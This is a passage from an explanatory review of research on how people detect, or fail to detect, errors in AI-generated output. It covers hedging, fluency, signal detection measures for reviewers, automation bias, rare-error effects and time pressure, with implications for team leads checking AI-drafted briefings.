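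Newer systems often display a reasoning trace, a record of the steps a model generated before its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested whether such traces mislead people. It defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct. With a reasoning trace, people judged 64.5% of the answers correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong. With a summary of the reasoning, they judged 58.5% correct, and 43.6% of those were wrong. False trust was especially high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against. These percentages depend on how many of the answers shown were wrong, so they can't be used to predict the error rate in an office. The comparison between formats is more useful there, since most briefings argue for their own recommendation.

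### Expressed uncertainty

People are much less likely to rely on an answer when the model says it is unsure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people used a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. They relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers beginning "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm quite sure it's" 92% of the time, though many writers would treat those two phrases as equivalent.

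The effect was much smaller when people saw a full response. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI system. Three other groups saw responses the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. In the first of these three, half the responses began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the second, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The third saw no hedges. Everyone could use any other resource.

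People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who saw no hedges. They also answered more questions correctly (72.8% compared with 63.9%). The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People who saw either kind of hedge reported using the system's answer less often, and those who saw the first-person wording also reported searching the web more often.

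Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the response was right. In an exploratory analysis, an impersonal hedge raised the share of correct final answers from 32.8% to 48.0% when the system was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the system was right. At those rates, a randomly placed impersonal hedge improves overall accuracy only if more than about 43% of the responses are wrong. First-person hedges did less harm relative to their benefit, raising accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowering it by 3.0 points when it was right.

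Hedges are therefore useful if models hedge more when they are wrong. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' expressions of doubt and confidence matched their accuracy poorly. That work predates current models, which may do better, but the incentives we saw earlier (benchmarks that reward guessing and raters who prefer confident answers) work against such an improvement. Supervisors should check hedged claims, without accepting confident ones just because they lack a hedge.

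Participants in these experiments read the AI response itself, whereas a team lead usually reads work that an analyst has based on it. While editing, the analyst can easily change "I'm not sure, but the market appears to be worth about €40 million" to "The market is worth €40 million." The lead would need to see the original response to know that the AI had expressed uncertainty.

### Fluency and polish

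Before AI models, a well-written report was some evidence of care, because a person who had spent a week on the prose had probably spent time on the facts too. Polish is now very little evidence of accuracy, but readers have had a lifetime to learn to treat it as a sign that the facts are right.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several AI models in three rounds, using separate criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. The evaluators often failed to keep these criteria separate. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed but wrong answers as credible. The study is largely interpretive and does not isolate the effect of polish from everything else that changed between rounds. Still, it suggests that giving accuracy and clarity separate boxes on a checklist won't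 guarantee that people judge them separately.

Evidence from everyday use also supports this, with important reservations. In February, Anthropic (2026) published a study of 9,830 conversations on its Claude.ai service. The conversations came from one week in January 2026 according to the main text, although a footnote gives the year as 2025. Automatic classifiers recorded whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, meaning a finished item such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

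Users gave more direction in these conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning.

Those drops are sizeable relative to how rare the behaviours are. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* gives overall rates of 20.3% for identifying missing context, 15.8% for questioning the reasoning and 8.7% for checking facts. With a drop of 3.7 points, the overall rate for checking facts implies that users did so in about 9.2% of conversations without an artifact and 5.5% of those with one, a fall of around two fifths.

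Anthropic lists possible explanations other than polish. Artifact conversations may involve tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing a user interface. Users may also check the work outside the conversation by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague, or they may silently compare a claim with what they already know. The classifiers cannot detect any of these checks. The differences are correlations from one week on one platform, whose users were probably more comfortable with AI than most people.

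Outside checks seem a particularly likely explanation for code, because people usually run it next. These checks happen less automatically for a briefing. An analyst can forward a formatted four-page document without opening its sources, and without any visible failure to alert them to mistakes.

### What users say they notice

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. About two thirds of the users said they had encountered a confabulation. Of these, 58% said they had recognised it by the poor quality of the content, and another 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Their descriptions included answers that contradicted common sense, were inconsistent or were "simply wrong".

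A survey like this will overstate how often confabulations look suspicious, because people can only describe the errors they caught, and they miss the convincing ones. One respondent said of confabulations, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

In the survey, 38% of respondents said they always verified ChatGPT's output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. These figures probably overstate how much people check, since some respondents who said they always checked also described accepting AI summaries without question. A quarter of respondents said they decided what to check by the consequences of an error, for example checking material for a university essay but not the answer to a casual question. This resembles category-based scepticism, but these respondents were considering how much an error would matter and seldom which kinds of content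 AI models tend to get wrong. A date in a routine briefing, for example, may be unimportant but still be the detail most likely to be false.

### Why a reader without the relevant knowledge has little to go on

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) offers a clue to what happens when a reader misses an error. In the study, 27 people viewed a series of photographs for six seconds each. After each photograph, they read a sentence about it, one word at a time, and judged whether it matched. Half of the AI-written sentences contained a confabulation, such as an object that was not in the picture. Scalp electrodes recorded the participants' brain activity (EEG) throughout.

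Participants judged about 84% of the sentences correctly. When they caught a confabulation, the false word produced a stronger response than an ordinary word in several time windows. Researchers associate the earliest window, about a tenth of a second after the word appeared, with attention. Zhu and colleagues associate the latest, at around six tenths of a second, with inference and retrieving information from memory. When participants missed a confabulation, their response did not differ significantly from their response to true words. A computer program trained on the recordings distinguished caught confabulations from true words very well, but it did little better than chance on missed ones.

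The sample was small, so the study could have missed a weak effect. The strong responses to caught errors may partly reflect the task, since participants were looking for mismatches and the brain responds to finding a target. The link to memory retrieval is an interpretation based on other studies of the same signals. With those limits, the result suggests that missed errors don't leave readers with a faint suspicion they could learn to heed, so a lead's lack of doubt about a briefing is weak evidence that it is correct.

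Zhu and colleagues suggest that recognition may depend on having the relevant knowledge, and they propose testing this with specialists in medicine, law and science. In their own experiment, everyone had that knowledge because they had just seen the photograph. A team lead reading about an unfamiliar field lacks the equivalent knowledge, and so may never notice implausibility or conflict with prior knowledge, the cues that would help an expert most.

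Contradictions are easier to spot, but spotting them can also require expertise. Suppose an AI-drafted briefing calls a drug a "first-line treatment" on page one and says on page three that doctors prescribe it only after other drugs have failed. A doctor will see the contradiction immediately, because a first-line treatment is the one doctors try first. A reader who doesn't know the term won't notice it. That reader has to rely on other warning signs, such as hedges and missing sources, which editing can remove. The only alternative is to distrust the kinds of output that AI often gets wrong, which requires knowledge of how AI fails but not of medicine.

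People can often find the knowledge they lack with a short search, but an AI answer can make the search seem unnecessary. In the medical experiment, people without the AI system reported searching the web for about 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those who saw its responses without hedges, though both groups had internet access. On the questions that the system got wrong, an estimated 65% of the first group's answers were correct, compared with 33% of the second group's.

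## How often do reviewers catch wrong AI output?

To judge how well a reviewer tells good work from bad, we need to know both the share of errors they catch (the catch rate) and the share of correct work they reject (the false-alarm rate). A team lead could catch every error by rejecting every AI-drafted briefing, or avoid rejecting any sound ones by approving them all, without being able to tell which briefings were wrong.

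In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying judgements based on uncertain evidence, to examine how reviewers catch wrong AI output. It separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they can detect errors) from their response bias (how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive).

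### Sensitivity and the threshold for flagging

Imagine that every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs cause more suspicion on average, but there is overlap, because some errors look fine and some true statements look odd. The reviewer flags anything that exceeds a certain threshold of suspicion. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for right ones, measured in standard deviations:

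*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. A reviewer who flags 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones therefore has a *d′* of about 2. A reviewer who flags right and wrong outputs equally often has a *d′* of zero, however many errors they catch.

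Suppose one lead flags 69% of wrong briefings and 31% of right ones, while a colleague who is more reluctant to flag catches 31% of wrong briefings and flags 7% of right ones. The first lead catches more than twice as many errors, but the two are about equally good at telling wrong briefings from right ones (both have a *d′* of about 1). The colleague could catch as many errors by flagging more briefings, but would also raise more false alarms.

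A general warning that AI makes mistakes may only lower reviewers' threshold for rejecting work, so they reject more sound work as well as more wrong work. Raising their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, requires a check that distinguishes them, such as opening the cited source. Langer and colleagues expect features of the task, the AI system and the person to affect both threshold and sensitivity. They also apply signal detection theory to unfair outputs, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before counting what reviewers caught or missed.

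Measuring either rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong, which is difficult in everyday use. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 real conversations with AI models and found that in 79% of the AI's failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of these users may have noticed the failure and closed the window, so the 79% is not a miss rate. Potts and Sudhof also replaced the 2024-era responses with new ones from three current models. Failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible in this sense.

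To test reviewers, researchers plant errors in AI output and see who finds them. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants to "verify, don't copy" but didn't tell them about the changes. The analysis covers 26 planted errors that a viewer could confirm from the video without specialist knowledge.

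Dong and colleagues counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as catching the error. By that measure, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. Since *z*(0.44) is about −0.15 and *z*(0.10) is about −1.28, their *d′* was about 1.1.

These experts detected errors better than chance but were reluctant to flag them. With the same sensitivity and a threshold midway between their average suspicion of correct scores and of wrong ones, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and wrongly flagged 29% of the correct scores. To catch 90% of the errors, they would have had to flag about 56% of the correct scores. Even these estimates assume that every error raises at least some suspicion. The EEG study described earlier found no sign of a reaction to missed confabulations. If an error looks exactly like correct work, reviewers who lower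 their threshold will catch it only as often as they wrongly flag correct work.

The experts caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and still only 55% of those off by four, the largest possible error on the 1-to-5 scale.

The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of their judgements on planted errors, and in 17% of those on correct AI scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. Each expert had already scored the video without the AI, so leaving that score alone was often the right response to a wrong AI score. In a briefing, however, the AI's text stays in unless the lead changes it.

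The experts also missed errors that had nothing to do with AI. One video on meiosis, a type of cell division, wrongly placed DNA copying in prophase I, a stage that begins after the DNA has been copied. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake. A low catch rate therefore doesn't always mean that reviewers trust AI too much, since people miss errors in human work too.

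### What makes reviewers flag more or less

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested several influences on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as a company's indirect emissions in 2020, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same kind of table. The first three tables were meant to create an impression of the AI, so the results covered only the other seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

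Half of the participants could flag a figure with one click, while the other half also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click, but the difference was no longer significant after Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for flagging a figure without making them worse at recognising errors.

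Whether a higher threshold does harm depends on how serious the mistakes are. If a wrong emissions figure would mislead investors and a false alarm takes someone a minute to clear up, the typing requirement is a bad idea. Similarly, an analyst who has to write a better paragraph whenever they object to an AI-drafted one is likely to object less often.

Attitudes to AI also predicted performance, and did so better than age, sex or ethnicity. Of the 2,784 participants, 1,230 had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in what appeared to be an unrelated survey. Those with more negative views flagged more figures, missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms. But four out of seven figures were wrong, which favours scepticism. If only one in 50 had been wrong, the sceptics' false alarms would have reduced their accuracy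 much more. Attitudes also weren't assigned at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways.

Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%, but they were not clearly more accurate than the rest. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. It also made no clear difference whether the AI's figures for the first three tables were all right or all wrong, perhaps because three tables were too few to change anyone's opinion of AI.

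In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. However, the experiment measured use, and people can use an AI less without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

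In Beck's experiment, the type of error made a larger difference than any of these influences. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Without that knowledge, they rejected correct figures as well as missing wrong ones, so being more willing to reject figures would not have solved the problem. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on correct ones.

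People may also judge the same mistake differently if they think an AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. The proposed grade was too harsh for some teachers' exercise, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others', which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or an AI grader, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

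When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed it gave final grades that were on average 1.39 points away from the fair grade, compared with 1.59 points for teachers who thought an AI had. That is a difference of 14%, which rises to about 22% (0.30 points) after adjusting for teachers' characteristics and location. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the average distances were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

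The label may still affect generous grades, because the margin of error for the lenient result was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades, which gives the asymmetry some support. Dong and colleagues' results show a similar pattern, with experts catching 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too critical. That comparison is based on only nine errors of the first type and 17 of the second.

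In the harsh case, the 5 was three points below the fair grade. Teachers had the information they needed in front of them, but they corrected only about half of that error, even when they thought the grade was a colleague's. An existing grade influenced them a great deal, and calling it AI-generated slightly increased that influence. A supervisor who worries only about deference to AI may overlook the larger problem that reviewers tend to stay close to whatever draft they receive.

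Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI grader seem competent, and in their analysis perceived ability accounts for most of the label's effect. I would not put much weight on this explanation, because the teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after they had graded the exercise, and they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, though by less when the grade was harsh. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a higher degree, taught humanities or described themselves as good with technology, but some of these group differences were uncertain. If the finding holds elsewhere, reviewers may check an AI system less closely when it wrongly rejects expense claims than when it wrongly approves them.

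### Relying too much and too little

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which training in AI did not protect doctors from wrong advice. The 44 doctors, all working in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

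Doctors given the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free ones. Their preferred diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These figures average all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors in the three altered cases. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the doctors given flawed suggestions chose the correct diagnosis in only about 62% of the altered ones.

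The doctors still got most of the altered cases right, but some may never have seen the errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Part of the difference may come from losing good advice in three cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI recommendations reduced the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals to significantly below its unaided level.

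Radiologists have made the opposite mistake. In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, in some cases with an AI system's estimate of the probability of each possible condition. The system's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. On average, the radiologists' diagnoses improved when they were given the patient's clinical history, but not when they saw the AI predictions.

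The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but by less than its accuracy justified. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias. On its own, it would only have made the AI less helpful. But the radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as separate evidence, even though the predictions and their own estimates were based on the same X-ray. This second mistake made the predictions harmful in some cases.

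Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a faint shadow on it raises the radiologist's estimate to 60%. The AI also reports 60%, because of the same shadow. Two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would justify an estimate of about 69%, but raising the estimate here would count the shadow twice, so it should stay at about 60%. A team lead can make the same mistake by treating an analyst's agreement with an AI-drafted briefing as a second opinion when the analyst has read nothing else on the subject.

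In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI predictions improved radiologists' diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped when the radiologist was unsure and did harm when the radiologist was confident. The researchers conclude that unless people learn to combine AI predictions with their own judgment better, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone. The AI was an image classifier that gave only probabilities, so the result may not apply to a language model whose answers come with fluent written arguments.

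The same people can rely on AI too much and too little. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician rejected the model's answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians therefore missed about a third of the chances to correct their own errors, and gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

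Physicians followed advice more often when it had a citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. They adopted 77% of the right advice they needed when it had a supporting citation and 34% when it did not. They also gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 65% of the time when the advice had a citation, compared with 8% when it did not. With citations, they accepted wrong advice almost as readily as right advice, so citations seem to have made it harder to tell the two apart. However, the questions with citations may have differed in other ways. In the quiz experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers, so the effect of a citation probably depends on whether people open it and what they find there.

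These results suggest that under-reliance is more likely when people have their own evidence and feel sure of their judgement, as some of the radiologists did. Over-reliance is more likely when the AI gives a finished answer that is difficult to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently. None of these experiments compared the two situations directly, and they differ in profession, type of AI and how they measured reliance. A team lead with a well-written briefing on an unfamiliar market has no judgement of their own to weigh against it, so over-reliance is the greater risk. An experienced lawyer reading an AI's comments on a contract may be more likely to dismiss a good point.

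### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a supervisor would tolerate in practice. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 AI scores, Beck and colleagues falsified more than half of the figures they counted, and the doctors given flawed suggestions got them in half their cases. In routine work with a strong model, a wrong figure may turn up only once in dozens of outputs. Research on visual search suggests that people would miss a larger share of the errors when they are this rare.

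In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and researchers vary how often one appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect also occurs in real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast cancer screening, clinicians missed cancers during ordinary screening, where about 1% of cases had cancer. Clinicians found those cancers in a test where half the cases had cancer. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the difference, because the ordinary cases appeared to involve real patients, while the test was obviously artificial. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that airport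 security officers are also susceptible, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when the hazards become rare.

A common explanation is that people raise their threshold for flagging when targets are rare, which is often sensible. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are wrong. A lead who approves everything is right 95% of the time. A lead with the catch rate and false-alarm rate of Dong's experts is right only about 88% of the time, because the false alarms outnumber the errors caught. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore learn to flag less. But a missed error can do far more harm than a false alarm, as a missed cancer does and a missed false figure in a contract may.

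If the threshold moves, false alarms should become less common as misses become more common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this pattern among people who label data for AI systems, who missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways to reduce the effect. The only one that worked was to add short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, and it also increased false alarms. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) also analyse the effect as a shift in the threshold, which is technically called the criterion.

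A higher threshold may be only part of the explanation. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* adds that people may stop searching too early when they rarely find anything. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that their attention drifts. Both seem plausible for a lead who has approved thirty sound briefings in a row. Telling the lead to be more suspicious could lower their threshold, but it would not help them catch an error in a paragraph they never properly read.

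Adding reviewers helps less if they all tend to miss errors. In most conditions of the labelling study, combining several people's judgements reduced both misses and false alarms. But in one condition where only 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining judgements did not reduce the misses. The arithmetic of majority voting explains why. If five people each independently miss 30% of errors, the majority misses about 16%, but if each misses 55%, the majority misses about 59%. A team could instead act whenever any reviewer objects, which would catch more errors but also mean acting on every reviewer's false alarms.

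There is less evidence on AI output. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice to doctors, warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* comes closer to testing this. Participants searched images for a letter T among Ls, with boxes that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. Even when the boxes were correct only half the time, people did better than they had without them. But a box on an image is much quicker to check than a claim in a briefing, because the searcher only has to look inside it.

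To test this directly, researchers would plant the same errors in AI-written text, once among mostly sound outputs and once among many wrong ones, and compare the catch rates. Anthis and colleagues varied the error rate, but they measured use rather than catch rates and went no lower than 10%. In Skitka's flight simulator the aid seldom missed an event, which is closer to routine work, but Skitka did not vary the miss rate. If the effect of rarity carries over to text, a lead whose AI model gets one briefing in 50 wrong should expect to catch a smaller share of its errors than the 44% that Dong's experts caught, even when the errors are just as easy to see.

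## Does deadline pressure let more errors through?

A short deadline could raise the risk of an undetected error in three ways. The analyst might check less before passing on an AI-drafted briefing, the team lead might check less after receiving it, or the lead might give the AI's answer more weight when deciding what to believe. Most experiments have tested the third by comparing people's answers with the AI's. Few have recorded how much people looked at before answering, and the experiment closest to the analyst's work contained no known AI errors to catch.

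### How much weight people give the AI's answer

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. This is a routine task, and a wrong estimate can make a later genetic test misleading. The participants first made their estimates without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from a working AI system. The predictions were very accurate on about half of the images and had sizeable errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

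Rosbach and colleagues counted the errors that the AI introduced using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. An estimate was correct if it fell on the right side of the cut-off. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (about 7%) had been correct in the first round but were now wrong, in line with a wrong AI prediction. Another 29 had gone from wrong to correct. On average, the AI still brought estimates closer to the true percentages.

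The harmful changes were equally common with and without the time limit, occurring in 19 of 280 estimates in each case. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

The evidence for greater severity is weak. Each side had 19 cases and the estimates varied widely, so the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 and could easily be due to chance. The AI also may not have caused all 38 changes, because people can give a different estimate when they see the same image two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI.

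There is better evidence on how far people moved towards the AI's answer across all the images. Researchers usually measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50%, and the pathologist's final estimate is 40%. The weight of advice is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 1 means adopting it completely, and a negative number means moving away from it. Whether a high weight is a mistake depends on the true figure. This pathologist should have moved further if the true figure is 50%, but any move towards the AI made the estimate worse if it is 25%.

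Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise. For the pathologist in the example, that rise would raise the final estimate from 39.6% to 40.8%.

Some of this rise may have nothing to do with the AI. The variant ignores the direction of a change, so a pathologist who moved from 30% to 20%, away from the AI's 50%, would still score 0.25. If people give less consistent estimates when hurried, their scores will tend to rise. Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression to predict the final estimates. Under time pressure, the AI's prediction had more weight (0.48 compared with 0.41) and the expert's own first estimate had less (0.50 compared with 0.57). That supports their interpretation, although a hasty first estimate would also predict the same person's next estimate less well.

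Relying on the AI may also have been sensible. Without AI, the time limit raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the limit and 12.2 with it. Experts with AI and a ten-second limit were therefore slightly more accurate on average than experts with neither.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, adds that the time limit barely affected people's confidence in their AI-assisted estimates, which averaged 3.63 out of 5 with the limit and 3.65 without. Rushed reviewers may therefore tell their lead they are as sure as they would be with more time.

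### When people in a hurry follow the AI, and when they don't

Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings on time pressure as mixed. They cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), by Stephen Rice and colleagues, as finding that people rely more on automation when time is short, and work by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey as finding that they rely on it less. In a 2009 follow-up, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues also found that people under time pressure were more likely to depend on an automated aid. This improved the overall result when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

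The disagreement with Rieger and Manzey is probably smaller than it sounds, because neither of their abstracts on time pressure reports lower reliance. In one study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people looked for target letters in a simulated medical image while the researchers tracked their mouse movements to see how much they searched. People searched less when time was short, and also when they had an automated aid. Rieger and Manzey take this to mean that people followed the aid without thoroughly checking it. The study is the most direct evidence that reviewers in a hurry check less. Searching less did not make the aided group worse at detecting targets, because the aid was highly reliable, but the group always did worse than the aid would have alone.

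Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had longer to consider it. Participants first answered a spatial reasoning or counting question on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers limited the time for each phase separately. The effect of the time limit for the first answer depended on the task.

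Whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own could explain much of the disagreement. The quickest way to finish is to keep whichever answer came first.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested both orders. In their second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary sick aliens, using rules shown on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the conditions had timers, including a 60-second countdown for each alien, which people could overrun. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior.

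| When people saw the AI's answer | Without timers | With timers |
|---|---|---|
| Before giving their own | 41% | 59% |
| After giving their own | 36% | 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% was statistically significant, while Swaroop and colleagues call the smaller rise marginal. About 40 of every 100 recommendations were flawed, so for people who saw the AI's answer first, the number of flawed recommendations that got through rose from about 16 to about 24 per 100. But half of the flawed recommendations were for acceptable medicines, and some people may have knowingly settled for one to save time.

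Time pressure hardly reduced overall accuracy for people who saw the AI's answer first. On a scale from 0 to 1, their accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while accuracy for people with no AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. In this experiment, people in a hurry did much better with AI than without it, but they also let more of its errors through. A supervisor who looks only at overall accuracy would miss the increase in uncaught AI errors.

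The order in which people see the AI's advice and make their own judgment could also explain two of the other results. The pathology experts had given their own estimates two weeks earlier, so they had no recent answer to stick to when the AI's prediction appeared. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen luggage X-rays in either 4.5 or 9 seconds. The shorter limit worsened performance when people saw the aid's advice before inspecting the X-ray, but not when they inspected the X-ray first. A later section considers inspecting first as a remedy.

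Some results don't show more errors getting through under time pressure. For another group, Swaroop and colleagues randomly chose for each alien whether to show the AI's answer before participants gave their own, afterwards, or not at all. This group followed flawed recommendations 50% of the time without timers and 44% with them.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found a different kind of effect when 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. In the time-pressure condition, participants earned a bonus only for correct answers within 30 seconds. When the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, the time limit made people less likely to accept correct advice that would have fixed a mistake, and less likely to keep a correct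 answer when the advice was wrong. In signal detection terms, they seem to have lost sensitivity, which is worse than a change in how readily they accept advice. In a further statistical analysis, pressure was clearly linked only to giving up correct answers.

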